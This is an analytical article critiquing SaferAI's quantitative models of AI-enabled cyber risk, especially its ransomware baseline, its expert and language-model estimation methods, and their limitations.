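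Such reactions can raise or lower the total damage. The invented criminal groups from earlier make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, which comes to $10 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate and nothing else changes, the damage rises to $20 million. If the higher profits then attract another 500 attempts, it rises to $30 million. If victims then improve their defences and the success rate drops to 6%, it falls to $18 million.

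Experts can allow for part of this when they estimate the frequency of attacks, because the methodology paper's instructions include considering whether AI would entice less sophisticated attackers. But the models hold defences fixed. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Slower adoption would only delay better defences, so this justification becomes less convincing the longer both sides have had AI.

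Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and had agreed on them more readily. As evidence that more detailed questions produce better estimates, he mentioned three studies from 1988 to 1996, cited in the textbook *Uncertain Judgments*. He cautioned that the studies are old and may not apply to models like SaferAI's. He was also unsure whether multiplying the better answers together still produces a better overall estimate.

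Roger thought experts' agreement on narrow questions was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that combines the steps. The organisers chose that model, so the procedure hides the disagreement instead of resolving it.

Kryś answered that experts may disagree about the total because each has a different attack in mind. Narrow questions put them all on the same scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the numbers. The methodology paper partly contradicts him. It says that experts may imagine different mechanisms even for narrow steps, so that their combined answers describe no coherent attack, and that broad questions avoid this because everyone is estimating the same outcome. Kryś conceded that one might want experts to interpret a scenario in their own ways, since averaging their answers would also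 average over many assumptions. He had no good counterargument to this, and SaferAI had not tested it.

His other, stronger argument is that a direct estimate of total damage doesn't show where the damage comes from. SaferAI wants its models to help people decide which defences to improve and which AI abilities to test. Experts could say what they think drives the total, but an explicit model makes it easier to find where two of them disagree.

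This justifies decomposition more as a way to explain risk than as a way to measure it, and Roger's objection was mostly about measurement. He argued that a model has to include every consideration that could greatly change the result. Besides the reactions of attackers and defenders, he named drastic intervention by governments or companies, and defenders' use of AI to find flaws in their own software. He expected a less transparent method that included these to be much more accurate than a transparent one that left some out. He still wanted data on narrow questions, but as one input to a broader judgment.

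Kryś agreed that the static nature of the models is "probably the biggest drawback for now", though he was not confident that direct estimates would handle it better. SaferAI would like to ask experts both kinds of question and use the direct estimates to find where its division into steps is unrealistic. It had not yet done so because of the time needed and the cost of paying cybersecurity experts. Roger, who said he didn't know the field well, also suggested a cheaper comparison, in which one group of experts would give its best judgment without any formal procedure. He doubted that narrow questions and a risk model would do much better.

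## Putting probabilities and dollar amounts on a scenario

Murray and colleagues published one of their nine baselines in full, the model of ransomware against small and medium firms. The attackers are OC3 groups of about ten people who work as affiliates, using ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operator and typically paying the operator about 20% of each ransom. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline damage at about $102 million a year worldwide.

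### Counting the attackers

Nobody keeps a register of affiliates, so the authors started from LockBit, a ransomware operator that had 193 of them at its peak. They assumed that the three leading operators had 150 affiliates each and that five others had 50 each, which makes 700. Then they narrowed the number down:

| Filter | Share kept | Affiliates left |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of about ten people at OC3 level | About a third | 200 |
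| Attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| Enter by exploiting a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

The starting figure may be too low because it includes the affiliates of only eight operators, and the authors estimate that about 80 are active.

The evidence for the third filter, double extortion, is particularly inconsistent. The authors used 40.9%, from one collection of statistics, because it was the easiest figure to apply. Three security companies found data theft in 83%, 93% and 96% of ransomware cases, while a survey by the security company Sophos found it in only 30% of attacks that encrypted data. Since the factors are multiplied together, a share of 30% would lower the $102 million to about $77 million, and 96% would raise it to about $245 million. The high figures probably include attacks that only steal data, which this scenario excludes,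 so $245 million is best treated as an upper limit.

The last two filters also treat shares of attacks as shares of groups. Perhaps all 80 groups make about 25 attempts of this kind a year each, rather than ten groups making 200 each. The total damage would be the same. But the report separates actors from attempts to see whether AI draws in newcomers, and that is harder to judge if the baseline number of actors is partly an artefact of the filters.

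For the range, they set several filters low or high at once, which gave 1 to 40 groups.

### Counting the attempts

In this model, an attempt begins when a group tries to exploit a flaw it has found, so scanning the internet for flaws doesn't count. Published figures often use much looser definitions. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would be about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people the authors assume work as affiliates.

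Kryś and his co-authors therefore made their own estimates, starting with how many attempts a group has time for. They assumed that half of all attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days. That averages 4.25 days, which they rounded up to five. With six of the ten members working on attacks, the group could make six attempts a week. They thought this was too many for such a small group and halved it, which gives about 150 a year.

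Their second estimate, 350 attempts a year, starts from past successes. They assumed that each person carries out three to four successful attacks a year and that about one attempt in ten succeeds, which gives about 35 attempts per person and 350 for the group. This is partly circular, because the model is supposed to calculate the success rate. It is also inconsistent with the rate the model produces, 6.4%, which would imply about 550 attempts. A third estimate, 400, is the number of attempts needed for one paid ransom a month, and it relies on the same assumed 10%.

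The report estimates 200 attempts per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500. It gives the most weight to the capacity estimate, which limits the effect of the circularity. At a 6.4% success rate, a group succeeds about 13 times a year, compared with 35 in the historical estimate.

The figure of 35 successes a year is itself doubtful. Three of the four data points behind it count successes per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole group. The report counts about 3,000 people across 700 affiliates, or roughly four each, so a group of ten would succeed about eight times a year. However, the report also cites about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025. Spread over 3,000 people, that is a little over three per person per year, which supports the figure of 35. Assuming 200 attempts is reasonable, but the evidence fits anything from eight to 35 successes.

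### The chance of success

These are the baseline probabilities for each step, with the authors' 5th and 95th percentiles:

| Step | Most likely | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 100% |
| Resource Development | 100% | 100% |
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% |
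| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 6.4%.

Because data on failed attacks are scarce, Kryś and his co-authors often had to reason from how well firms defend themselves. For Privilege Escalation, they cite a survey in which 34% of medium-sized companies used multi-factor authentication, compared with 87% of large ones. This suggests that the step is easier against smaller firms, but it doesn't show whether attackers succeed 50% or 80% of the time. They usually accepted the changes that their expert reviewers suggested, but they acknowledge that showing reviewers finished numbers may pull the reviewers' own estimates towards those numbers.

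### The damage from each success

The damage has two parts, the ransom and the cost of recovery. The authors estimated an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and assumed that 30% pay. The average over all successful attacks is therefore $165,000. Recovery, including lost business, costs about $650,000, so the total is $815,000. Rounding this to $0.8 million, they calculated:

**10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year**

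The $550,000 payment figure is weakly supported. Sophos reported an average payment of $106,000 for firms of this size. The report treats this as a median and multiplies it by about five, the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier Sophos survey. Using $106,000 directly would lower the damage per attack by only about 16%, though, because recovery costs make up four-fifths of the total. The recovery figure also comes from Sophos, which asked firms about their most significant attack and so may have overstated the typical cost.

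However, the model also leaves out some losses, which lowers its estimate. According to the table, 60% of attempts get into the network but only 6.4% complete every step. More than half of all attempts therefore get in but fail later. The model assigns them no damage, though some of those victims would have to pay for a clean-up.

As a check, the report scales up the ransom income of these ten groups to all 3,000 affiliate members and gets about $600 million a year. The analytics company Chainalysis estimated actual 2024 payments at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the assumed 3,000 members, and the check doesn't test recovery costs.

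### From ranges to a distribution

The $102 million comes from multiplying most likely values. For their main results, the authors instead fitted a curve to each range and drew random values from it. They used beta distributions for probabilities, since these stay between 0 and 1, and a related curve called PERT for quantities such as the number of groups. A PERT curve has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, and its mean is:

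**mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6**

A long upper tail can raise the mean well above the most likely value. For example, if the limits for the number of groups were 1 and 55 and the most likely value was 10, the mean would be 16.

In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's curves. Suppose one expert expects ten attacks with a 5% chance of success and another expects 20 with a 10% chance. They predict 0.5 and 2 successes, an average of 1.25. Picking an expert separately for each factor would lower the average to 1.125 and make the extremes rarer. Using one expert per run preserves each expert's general optimism or pessimism, though the computer still draws each factor independently.

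The resulting ranges are wide. With language models as the estimators, the ransomware scenario at the 2025 level has a 5th percentile of $8.8 million and a 95th percentile of $1.75 billion. The difference between the most likely value, $103 million, and the $102 million baseline doesn't measure how much AI adds, because the first figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the baseline comes from simple multiplication.

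This range reflects uncertainty about the average yearly damage and gives little indication of how bad an exceptional year could be. If one successful attack in a thousand cost $1 billion and the others cost $800,000 each, the average would be about $1.8 million, more than double the usual cost. Experts can easily overlook such an event when estimating the "highest plausible" average. The authors suggest modeling extreme losses separately.

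### How AI enters the estimates

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to re-estimate the ransomware scenario. Each expert judged ten factors at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 cases. For each case, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario.

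Each factor depends on one benchmark. The number of groups, the number of attempts and the early steps depend on BountyBench, while Lateral Movement, encryption and both kinds of damage depend on Cybench. Some of these links are weak. The report ties ransom size to Cybench because that benchmark includes cryptography puzzles, but acknowledges that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark. In the workshop, many experts found it hard to judge from these tasks whether AI would help criminals negotiate. They also said the main barrier to becoming an affiliate may be gaining an operator's trust, since LockBit had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin.

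Turning a real system's score into one of the five levels requires another approximation. The best BountyBench system that Kryś and his co-authors knew of solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. The experts were therefore judging a hypothetical system whose successes followed the difficulty ranking more closely than the real system's did.

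### Language models as substitute experts

For the other eight scenarios, the authors prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Kryś and four others also wrote a separate SaferAI report on this method.

Kryś and his co-authors tested the approach on the ransomware scenario, for which they had estimates from both human experts and a language model. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if a model's figures for groups, attempts and damage were each half the human ones, its total would be an eighth as large. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

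The human and language model estimates aren't quite comparable because they used different Cybench puzzles for the 2025 level. The human experts' estimates were for a system that could solve a puzzle the fastest human team had finished in 11 minutes, while the language model's were for one that could solve a puzzle that had taken the fastest team 43 minutes. The human experts therefore predicted more damage from a system that was weaker on that benchmark.

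The humans' estimates may also have been wrong. One person gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The language model sometimes wrongly predicted less risk from a more capable system, even though the prompt specified that the system could also solve all the easier tasks.

*Scalable Delphi* repeated the exercise with two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both were again close to the human experts on probabilities and further away on counts. Opus predicted larger increases than the experts did for highly capable AI, so language models do not always give lower estimates than humans. Both models also gave low figures for the ransom. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had started from the $165,000 average over all victims instead of the $550,000 paid by those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz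 reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level.

They also found that changing the underlying model altered the answers about twice as much as changing the specialist it played. SaferAI simulated five specialists with only one model, so their close agreement probably understates the uncertainty.

### Where the added risk comes from

Estimated risk rose in seven scenarios at the 2025 level, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Estimated risk was higher again at the saturated level. The report uses Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its contributors, to estimate how much each factor contributed to the change. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its change. Suppose AI doubles the success rate, increases the number of actors by half and lowers the damage per attack by a fifth. The total rises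 2.4-fold. The success rate gets 52% of the attribution, the number of actors 31% and the damage −17%, with the absolute values adding up to 100%.

No factor dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest. The reasons for this in the language model's output included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure. These percentages show each factor's share of the change rather than the size of the change, so a factor can have a large share in a scenario where AI makes little difference.

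The results for individual steps are less settled, so defenders shouldn't rely on the exact ranking of tactics. The report's summary lists three tactics with the most uplift (Execution, Impact and Initial Access), while the main text adds Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. Initial Access is on both lists, but its estimated probability fell in some scenarios.

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI's post uses the human estimates and looks at bottlenecks, the steps where attackers most often fail. Without AI, Privilege Escalation was a bigger obstacle than Lateral Movement, but with AI at the 2025 level the order was reversed. A defender who prepared for the first situation might invest in the wrong place. The baseline order is not robust, however, because the most likely values in the table already make Lateral Movement the harder step, with a 65% chance of success against 70% for Privilege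 Escalation. Privilege Escalation probably came out as harder because its range extends down to 25%, which lowers its average.

### The two scenarios where risk fell

In the language model's explanation, the risk was lower in espionage and in ransomware against large firms because unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is possible, but such attackers could also stop using a tool that didn't help them, and the explanation itself included the caveat that the most capable ones would limit the problem.

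A more mundane explanation is that the baseline ranges were often lopsided, and the language model tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the earlier PERT example, the most likely number of groups was 10 and the mean was 16. If the model raised the most likely number by a tenth, to 11, but gave limits of 5 and 17, the mean would fall by almost a third, to 11.

Murray and colleagues think both causes contributed. They see the same effect in individual factors of other scenarios, where increases in other factors usually outweighed it. Some of the seven increases may therefore be too small, and the two decreases are poor evidence that AI reduced risk.

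### After late 2025

The 2025 level is now out of date. SaferAI based it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Cybench and an agent using OpenAI's o3 for BountyBench, and suspected even then that the BountyBench results were outdated. The two OpenAI models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in 2026 belong to a later generation. The saturated level may be a better guide to such systems, but it is the top of the scale, so the risk models can't represent any further improvement once a system can solve every task.

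In a related objection, Roger wrote that benchmark scores provide little information about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview. Kryś agreed that relying on two benchmarks was "probably the main limitation of the current approach". He said SaferAI was working on adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents.

In its post, SaferAI also promised to release all nine models with their estimates. It had not yet tested them against incident data but planned to, and it asked for help from people with access to such data. The models predict more attacks in most scenarios, with the largest increases in phishing and data breaches. A rise in recorded attacks would be consistent with that prediction but wouldn't confirm it, because attacks can increase for other reasons. Attack counts also can't be used to check the dollar estimates. The ransomware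 baseline implies about 130 successful attacks a year worldwide. To check even that number, researchers would need records that identify the size of the attacking group, how it got in and how large the victim was.
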